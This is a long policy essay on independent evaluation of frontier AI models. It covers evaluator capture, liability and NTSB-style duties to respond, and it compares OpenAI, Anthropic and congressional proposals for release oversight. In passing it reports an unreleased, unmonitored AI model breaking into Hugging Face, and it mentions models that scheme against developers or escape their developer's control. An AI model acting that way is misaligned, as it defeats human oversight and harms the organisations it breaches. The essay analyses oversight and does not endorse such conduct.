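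Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start it. Pooling the money is a good idea, but the Forum is the developers' industry body. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and the plants controlled neither. An AI fund run by the companies would make each evaluator less dependent on a single developer, but all evaluators would still depend on the industry's goodwill.

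METR accepts no fees but uses developers' models for free. This free access can bias even an honest evaluator's results, because an agent with a small computing budget may fail a task it would complete with a larger one. The problem is worse if an evaluator limited to findings is allowed to report the low score but not its opinion that the budget was too small.

American weapons testing offers a partial answer. Each weapon's budget pays for its tests, but the director has to approve the planned funding before testing starts. An AI developer could likewise supply the computing power while someone else decides how much the tests require. No experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested this arrangement.

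### Staff who change sides

Stigler's theory suggests that evaluators are easier to capture when they hope to work for the companies they test. Developers want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models, often at much higher pay. A findings-only mandate may help slightly, because evaluators would not have to sign advice that angers a future employer. But it would not stop an evaluator from ending the search for a dangerous ability a week early, and readers of the report would not know this had happened.

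Working closely with a company can also bias people who don't want a job there. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when the incentives changed. This is somewhat reassuring about the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, if someone outside the companies checks a sample of their work.

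A long ban on moving between developers and evaluators would be hard to sustain with so few qualified people. The weapons law has narrower limits, which bar a contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests of the contractor's own product and stop the director from hiring advisers who worked on the weapon under test. The director can waive the restriction on advisers, but an inspector general reviews each waiver. A similar rule for AI would let a former OpenAI engineer test a Google model but not a model they had helped build.

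FDA advisers' votes correlate with their ties to a single drug company. This gives this approach some support, but the correlation is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this if the company picks the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which also lets them decide when to use one.

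A findings-only mandate could make this problem harder to see. An evaluator that wants business can become known for easy tests rather than lenient advice, and customers will find an easy set of tasks harder to notice than a long run of favourable recommendations. In Gujarat, low prices were a sign of leniency, because an honest audit cost more than most plants paid. AI evaluators could publish the hours and computing power they spent on each model, so that readers could spot tests that used too little of either to be thorough.

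Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but it would be hard to copy exactly for AI. Dozens of firms could measure factory smoke, but very few can test whether a model schemes against its developers. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A regulator or an independent fund could, for example, assign an evaluator to a developer for two years and then assign a different one. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest or a security risk, but not because of a record of harsh reports.

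### Separating the tester from the adviser

When one organisation both tests a model and advises on its release, a developer has to win over only that organisation. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that when regulators might collude with the firm they oversee, splitting tasks and sources of information among several regulators may leave each with less room to abuse its position. It also shows that competition between regulators can make collusion easier to prevent.

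Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of winning over any one evaluator. If two evaluators test the same model separately, and pressure on one doesn't affect the other, the chance of winning over both is 9 per cent. Splitting the work between a tester and an advisory panel doesn't give the same protection if the panel sees only what the tester sends it. A developer that gets the tester to choose easy tasks also misleads the panel, without approaching any of its members.

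The split helps only if the panel has its own evidence. A second evaluator could, for example, rerun a random fifth of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The developer would still have a reason to press the testers, but it could no longer count on a false score going unnoticed.

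## Who answers for a release if the evaluator only reports?

Splitting the work between a tester and an adviser makes pressure less effective, but it also gives everyone someone else to blame. Suppose the hypothetical model from the opening example goes on sale and criminals use it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital would want to know who decided that this risk was acceptable, and whether it can sue them.

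| Arrangement | Who must give reasons | Whom the hospital might sue | How blame can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator reports, developer decides** | The developer, if a law or its own policy requires it | The developer; the evaluator mainly if it misdescribed its tests | The developer cites the reassuring scores, and the evaluator replies that it never called the model safe |
| **Evaluator recommends, developer must respond** | Both, in writing | The developer; perhaps the evaluator, if it carelessly advised release | A developer that took the advice can blame the evaluator, but one that refused it cannot |
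| **Evaluator or agency decides** | Whoever made the decision | The developer, unless approval protects it; a private certifier in some countries; a government agency rarely | The developer cites the approval, and the approver says the developer gave it bad data |

Under American law, government approval of a product can protect both its maker and the approving agency from lawsuits by people the product hurts. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that passed the FDA's strictest review. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Court barred claims that the government had been careless in certifying an airliner that later caught fire.

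This outcome depends on how legislators write the law. A year after *Riegel*, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the same court let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the FDA had approved, because the drug statute differed from the device statute. A law giving an agency power over AI releases could likewise state that approval is no defence.

### Who recommends and who decides inside a developer

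OpenAI already has a body that recommends whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each release the framework covers. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

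The same executives appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, and its employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. But the framework doesn't require executives to tell the public when they overrule the group. Outside evaluators are even further from the decision, because their evidence goes to the group along with all the other evidence.

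These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra, in *Path to Astra*, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The Financial Times had also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team still exists.

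Anthropic's policy, last revised in July 2026, names no advisory committee like OpenAI's. Staff draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide on deployment. That officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, and so helps write the rules for their own decisions.

The two executives usually approve the report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, along with the internal criticism. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose much the same risk. This exception is sensible because any developer in a race can make that argument. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

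Companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like, though some of their promises are now legally enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets the state seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet such laws, and said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Ignoring the Safety Advisory Group might therefore break company policy without breaking the law.

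Both companies' procedures also cover more than launches. They need to, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and an evaluator that gave advice only at launch would not have advised on it. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

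### What a written warning changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious danger. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes. The board had no regular system for monitoring aircraft safety, and the judge found it plausible that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

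A director who received only the score of 18 out of 30 could plausibly say later that nobody had explained what it meant. That would be much harder to say about a letter advising the company to delay the launch. A plaintiff could also use the letter to argue that the company knew about the danger, which can turn a claim of carelessness into one of recklessness.

Directors can act on the letter only if they receive it. At OpenAI, the advisory group's recommendation goes to executives, and the framework does not require anyone to pass an outside evaluator's advice to the board. Requiring evaluators to send their reports to the directors as well as the safety team would take almost no extra effort. It would also improve a findings-only report, particularly if the report included a plain explanation of the scores.

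A recommendation to release has the opposite legal effect, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. That makes the recommendation worth paying for even if no customer reads it. Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer an evaluator that either recommends release or says nothing. Their lawyers may also ask evaluators to give bad news by telephone rather than in writing.

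Publishing the advice makes this harder. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 alongside its own explanation, so a court could read both. The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November have protocols for settling disputes and publishing results, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An important test of those protocols will be whether they produce a written record of any disagreement.

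### Advice that a government department must answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents, but it cannot enforce its recommendations. Congress created it in 1967 alongside the Department of Transportation, which provided its funding and administrative support. A 1974 law made it fully independent because the department's agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), might have contributed to the accidents under investigation.

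*Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable for whatever it adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. Each year the secretary must also report to Congress on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadlines.

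In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedure for replying to NTSB recommendations. The department now has 30 days to reply to urgent recommendations, and its agencies must meet the NTSB at least quarterly and report any impasse to the secretary's office. The statute requires the department to say when it refuses a recommendation, but under the new procedure officials must "identify barriers" to adoption. This wording may make it harder for a reader to tell who refused, because a barrier sounds like something that happened to the department.

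Judging by how its recommendations are closed, the NTSB's advice is usually taken. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the agency issued 131 recommendations in 2025 and closed 76 from that or earlier years, 67 of them (88 per cent) as acceptably resolved and 9 as unacceptably resolved. That rate is close to the almost 82 per cent that the NTSB once gave for its whole history. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported the earlier figure when the total stood at about 12,100 recommendations.

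Other counts are less favorable. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* covers 1,396 recommendations to the FAA since 2000. The NTSB closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) gives a journalism centre's finding that the federal railway regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. The NTSB's percentages rely on its own grading of agencies' replies, and they leave out recommendations that are still open. If an agency stalls on a recommendation for ten years, the percentages don't fall until the NTSB gives up and closes it.

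Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position, using a system called ADS-B Out. The NTSB has had a recommendation open in some form since 2008 that the FAA also require ADS-B In, which lets pilots receive other aircraft's broadcasts. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* cites the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying the board had made such recommendations 17 times, and notes practical and cost objections.

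On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter's pilots got no alert, but NTSB (2026) estimated that ADS-B In could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. The jet's pilots would have had 59 seconds' warning instead of 19.5. By that August, a senior FAA official had assured the NTSB that the agency now fully supported requiring ADS-B In (Broderick, 2025).

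Even then the change stalled. The Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The NTSB objected that the House bill, the ALERT Act, did not carry out its recommendation. In July 2026, WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* quoted Homendy saying the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the crash.

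So a duty to respond can lead to 17 years of paperwork without getting the equipment installed. The duty did make clear whose decision this was. Nobody could claim that the danger was unknown or that the investigators had approved the delay. The NTSB also named the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations" about collision risk near the airport as part of the probable cause.

The FAA sometimes has good reason to refuse an NTSB recommendation, because it has to consider what a rule would cost airlines and private pilots, while the NTSB doesn't have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost. An AI evaluator could likewise advise only on safety, as long as everyone understood that the developer or regulator still had to consider the benefits of release.

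There are two obstacles to copying the arrangement. The 90-day rule applies to a government department, which exists to serve the public and reports to Congress, whereas an AI developer would have to reply only if a new law or a contract required it. The rule also deals with accidents that have already happened. A reply 90 days after a launch would come too late to inform the release decision, so the developer would have to reply before launching.

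Congress also barred plaintiffs seeking damages from using any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence, though they may use the investigators' separate factual reports. The NTSB can therefore name a cause bluntly without deciding who pays. An AI law could similarly protect evaluators' recommendations while leaving their findings admissible. The disadvantage is that the hospital could not show a jury the letter advising against release.

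### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Critics of official approval argue that it moves blame from the maker to the approver and makes users less careful. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, is the hardest to answer for anyone who wants evaluators to approve products.

PIP, a breast implant maker, needed a CE mark to sell its implants in Europe, and to get one it had to hire a private certifier. It chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which examined the implants' design file and PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times, always with advance notice. It did not test finished implants or inspect the company's business records.

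PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its design file, and hid the evidence before the visits. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, surgeons had put PIP implants into several hundred thousand women around the world. In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. The company had gone bankrupt and had no money to compensate its victims, so many of them sued the certifier.

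One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in Germany. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch. Her case went to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court also held that the purpose of certification was to protect patients, but left national courts to decide when a careless certifier had to compensate them. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June because TÜV Rheinland had no reason to be suspicious.

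French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to more than 1,600 women and several distributors. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

TÜV Rheinland's certificate did not excuse the breast implant maker PIP, whose founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison. Blame shifted to TÜV Rheinland mainly because it was solvent and PIP was bankrupt. With AI, the developer would usually have more money than the evaluator. An evaluator such as METR could not compensate a city for a power cut, and the threat of such a claim might only lead it to stop testing. When Congress increased the credit rating agencies' liability, they refused to let their ratings be quoted.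 It would make more sense to hold an evaluator liable for misreporting what it did than for failing to foresee a disaster, and to require the developer to carry insurance.

The complaint about lulling users is more convincing, though nobody knows how many women would have chosen other implants without the CE mark. Patients couldn't tell from the mark that TÜV Rheinland had never tested a finished implant. A statement that it had read the design file and visited eight times by appointment would have reassured them much less. This is a good reason to publish findings, but it doesn't show that evaluators should withhold their conclusions. Patients who read that statement would still have needed someone to explain whether eight visits by appointment were enough.

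AI evaluators face a problem like that of the switched gel, because a developer can change a model after the tests. An evaluator needs some way to confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested. A 2017 EU regulation now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI evaluator could repeat a few tests on the public version of a model without telling the developer which account was running them, which would cost much less than visiting a factory.

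### Blame for harm but not for delay

Having to make recommendations could make evaluators too cautious. An evaluator would face wide public criticism if it recommended release and the model helped cause a disaster, but hardly anyone except the developer would complain if it recommended delay and a useful product arrived three months late.

In the earlier calculation, a release worth $2 billion was justified if the probability of a $500 billion catastrophe was below 0.4 per cent. Suppose the evaluator expects to take the blame for all of the harm but for only a tenth of any lost benefit. It will then recommend release only if the probability is below 0.04 per cent. If the probability is 0.2 per cent, the expected harm is $1 billion, half the benefit, but the evaluator would still advise against release.

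Evaluators that depend on developers for access also feel pressure to be lenient, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the pressure to be cautious. If the developer only has to respond to the evaluator's recommendation, excessive caution does less damage, because the developer can publish its reasons and release the model anyway. An evaluator with a binding veto would do more harm by being too cautious, and would have more reason to be cautious, since it alone would take the blame.

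One problem with an evaluator that only reports is that events may never prove it wrong. If it reports that a model scored 18 out of 30 and the model later shuts down a power grid, the reported score is still accurate. It is also still accurate if a later tester with better tools gets a higher score.

Recommendations are also hard to check. If an evaluator advises a delay and the developer agrees, nobody finds out what an earlier release would have done. If the developer releases the model anyway and nothing happens, that is weak evidence that the advice was wrong, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would not cause one 99 times out of 100.

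Better records would help with both. Before launch, the evaluator could deposit a dated file with somebody outside the developer, containing:

- the exact version of the model it tested
- its findings, the hours and computing power it used, and what it did not test
- probabilities for events that outsiders could later confirm, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a company within six months
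- any recommendation, the risk limit behind it, and the result that would change it

The developer would add its reply and the name of the person who made the decision. After the launch, someone would record which of the events happened, which abilities other testers found, and what losses any delay had caused.

Forecasts of lesser events are useful because those events happen often enough to test the forecasts. Suppose an evaluator gives 20 unrelated events a 5 per cent chance each. It should expect about one of them to happen. If its forecasts were accurate, four or more would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so that result would mean the evaluator had either been very unlucky or underestimated the danger. If an evaluator was too cautious, fewer events would happen than it forecast, though it would take more forecasts to be sure. Evaluators limited to reporting findings could not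 make these forecasts unless their mandate allowed it, but they could still publish how often later testers found something they had missed.

The same title of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to send Congress a list every July of the recommendations to the transport secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed in the past year because it found the response unacceptable, with any explanation from either side. A similar list for AI could record disagreements without revealing attack methods or trade secrets. It could show which developer refused which advice, the reasons for the refusal, and who signed it.

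## What role do the main proposals give the evaluator?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and two members of Congress each drew up plans for federal oversight of frontier models. All of these plans let evaluators do more than report findings, but none lets them make a binding decision. The plans differ in what the evaluator has to conclude and how the government can act on that conclusion.

A hypothetical dispute helps show how the proposals differ. An evaluator studies how much a new model helps beginners with laboratory work. It concludes that, even with safeguards on, the model poses a serious risk of helping someone make and release a dangerous virus. The developer, which wants to launch in two weeks, replies that the beginners had better equipment than a real attacker would and that its filters would catch most requests for such help.

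### Auditing a developer against its own rules

State laws require the least outside evaluation. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it launches a model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an outside audit. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely.

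OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, builds on those two laws and on Illinois's SB 315. Its minimum requirements include a yearly outside audit of large developers. The audit requirement probably comes from SB 315, since neither of the other two laws has one.

The auditor in this scheme would give an opinion on compliance, not on risk. If a developer's framework promised to run a biology test and install a filter, and the developer did both, the auditor would report that it had complied, even if the auditor thought the filter was far too weak. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable because the developer already decided that when it wrote the framework.

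In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out that the audit also would not test whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified.

Under California's law, the developer in the invented case could launch on schedule. It would have to follow its own framework and describe its risk assessments truthfully, but it would not need the evaluator's agreement or have to answer the evaluator's objection.

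### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

CAISI now tests models by agreement with their developers, and the blueprint would make testing a legal requirement. Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal standing, more money and better access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers of the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before releasing them to the public.

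CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It would recommend mitigations, but would not recommend whether to release the model or "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and how it responded to them.

In the invented case, CAISI might advise the developer to answer detailed virology questions only for verified researchers. The developer could publish that advice, explain why it disagreed, and release the model anyway. If people later died, their families could use the published advice in court, because OpenAI opposes giving developers blanket protection from liability.

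Khan thinks publicity and lawsuits can work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither can undo a release. She calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement".

Her sharpest criticism is that the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware. Suppose the law allowed 30 days, each evaluation took three weeks, and CAISI could run only two at once. If three models arrived together, the number Anthropic and OpenAI launched between them on one day in September, CAISI would finish two after 21 days and the third after 42. The third model's developer could release it on day 31, with no findings to publish or advice to answer.

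The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, as Khan observes. A developer that expected bad results could submit its model at the same time as its rivals. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, and in this example two weeks would be enough. The extension needs a limit because otherwise CAISI could block a model by working slowly, which OpenAI has good reason to fear.

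The default also affects who wants CAISI to have enough money. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer in a hurry benefits if CAISI is underfunded, whereas an extension would give that developer a reason to ask Congress for more evaluators. Khan estimates that a House draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the scarcest resource to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more.

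Another of OpenAI's proposals would have the opposite effect. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that wanted government customers would need somebody to finish the tests. But the rule requires only that an evaluation has taken place. As the blueprint is worded, the model in the invented case would qualify despite the evaluator's conclusion about the virus.

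### The case against a single gatekeeper

OpenAI argues that developers should remain free to share models with outside evaluators, researchers and red-teamers before or during CAISI's review. It says a strong system needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

This is a good argument for having several testers, because one team can easily miss what another finds. It isn't an argument against giving someone the power to stop a release. The FDA can consult a dozen outside experts and still make one decision. OpenAI also writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but it leaves each release decision to the company that built the model.

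A better argument against a gatekeeper is that a government might abuse the power. Khan, who is critical of the blueprint overall, accepts that it is legitimate to try to prevent a single government censor from controlling releases. But she doubts that the country needs a new industry of private assessors. She thinks that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with less risk of capture.

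### Anthropic's framework: how a finding becomes a verdict

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. Under it, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least one qualified outside evaluator would regularly examine the models and safeguards and make its own assessment of these risks.

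The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models. It would publish a review of the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially about the level of risk. Anthropic sets almost the same terms for its own reviewers, but also requires advice on how to reduce the risk.

Anthropic is less definite about enforcement, and offers legislators a set of options to combine. In one, a government agency could act only if it identified one of four violations:

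- The developer or evaluator had not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review had found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on launching further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic calls this "cabined discretion", because the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

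The fourth violation gives legal force to the word the evaluator uses to describe the risk. The evaluator would not recommend for or against a release, but if it called the risk "significant", the agency could act against the developer. If both the evaluator and the developer called the risk "low", and the paperwork was in order, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists were alarmed. Credit ratings acquired legal consequences in much the same way, without the rating agencies changing what they wrote.

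The evaluator can't stop a launch itself. An alarming finding allows the government to stop one but doesn't require it to, while a reassuring finding forbids the government from doing so. This makes a favourable review very valuable to a developer. It also gives developers a strong reason never to use the word "significant" in their own reports.

The framework doesn't define the word. In the invented case, the evaluator called the risk "serious", and the agency and the developer might spend months arguing over whether that meant the same thing. A fixed scale with a range of probabilities for each level would help, although evaluators would still struggle to place a model on it.

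If "serious" did count, the agency could act despite the developer's disagreement, though the developer could challenge the remedy in court. Legislators could also choose a version in which the agency had to sue for any remedy. Timing is a bigger problem, because the framework does not require a review before each launch and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". The developer could probably launch in two weeks and face the agency afterwards.

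There is a reasonable case for limiting the agency's discretion. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models without publicly naming a test result. Limits would prevent an official from using a private view of the risk as cover for a political grudge. But they might also force an agency with secret intelligence about a terrorist group's use of a model to wait for a private evaluator to reach the same conclusion.

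The third violation deserves more attention because it would let the agency act if an evaluator reported having too little access. A developer therefore could not escape a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But in several respects the draft gives evaluators less influence than the framework does.

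Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny adds that the injuries would have to be serious and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

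Commerce could not issue the order itself. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

In the invented case, the evaluator would first have to decide whether the risk was imminent. An attacker might need months to make the virus, and if the evaluator considered that too remote, it would have no duty to send the 72-hour report and the developer could launch. If it did send the report and Commerce went to court, the evaluator's opinion would count only as far as it persuaded the judge. Under the framework, by contrast, a finding of significant risk could be enough for the agency to act, without proof that disaster was close.

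The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, complained that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A defender could answer that the judge would weigh these harms only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But listing only the harms of blocking the model could still encourage a judge to give them more weight.

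Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits, because the draft sets no licensing requirement or standards for them and they could certify themselves. Commerce could not fix this later, because the draft would never allow it to set standards for evaluators.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, which held that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. However, Hashim says the draft has better provisions than its main rival on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

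Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft in response to safety advocates' anger. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the language on state laws "not precise enough". In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted Congress to pass.

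Mowshowitz accepted that a company would propose a law that fell short of its ideal, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered this text as a starting point for negotiation. The insistence on a court makes more sense as protection against a repeat of June, when Anthropic lost access to its own market without a hearing, but that doesn't explain why the evaluators should need no qualifications.

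### The FRONTIER Act asks whether the benefits are worth the risk

The draft's main rival is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote. Obernolte introduced it in July as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

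The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have written CAISI into law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license private evaluators, and it would override state rules on frontier developers' audits, disclosures and incident reports.

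Developers would need one or two kinds of outside opinion, depending on their size. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework and could recommend ways to improve compliance.

A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its framework, practices and safeguards were good enough. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, welcomes this approach because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law. A supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that tying the duties to spending spares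 smaller companies needless red tape.

The evaluator's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is very close to the earlier rule that favours release if the expected harm, p × H, is less than the benefit, B.

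The bill gives no value for B or H, the cost of a catastrophe, so the evaluator would have to choose both, and the choice could decide whether a developer passed. This brings the evaluator closer to a release recommendation than any other plan does, although the bill never uses the term. It also raises the democratic objection that nobody elected the evaluator to put a price on a catastrophe. The Under Secretary could partly answer that objection, because an evaluator would need to have its methods officially approved to get a licence. The government could require every evaluator to use the same published values.

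### Thirty days of correspondence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned its earlier conclusions. It would send its regular report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text first. In the invented case, the evaluator would describe the weakness and recommend repairs, and the clock would start:

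1. Within 14 days, the developer would have to tell the evaluator what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations.
2. Within another 7 days, the evaluator would have to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

The developer could reply that it would do nothing. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to reply, but not for refusing the advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when repairs become mandatory, and those rules could give the advice much more force. Unless they required repairs, the developer could launch on day 14, a week before the evaluator's second opinion was due.

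The public would see the original objection, with redactions. But the bill does not require the developer to publish its reply or the evaluator's second opinion. OpenAI's blueprint is better on this point, since it would have developers publish how they responded.

An evaluator's licence would also depend on its advice. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the evaluator had identified the failure and recommended adequate repairs that the developer did not make. The bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing the licence would be their main worry. The safest course would be to report every weakness and recommend many repairs. The rule would therefore reward both candour and excessive caution, and evaluators would be assessing repairs they had proposed themselves.

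### When the commerce secretary can step in

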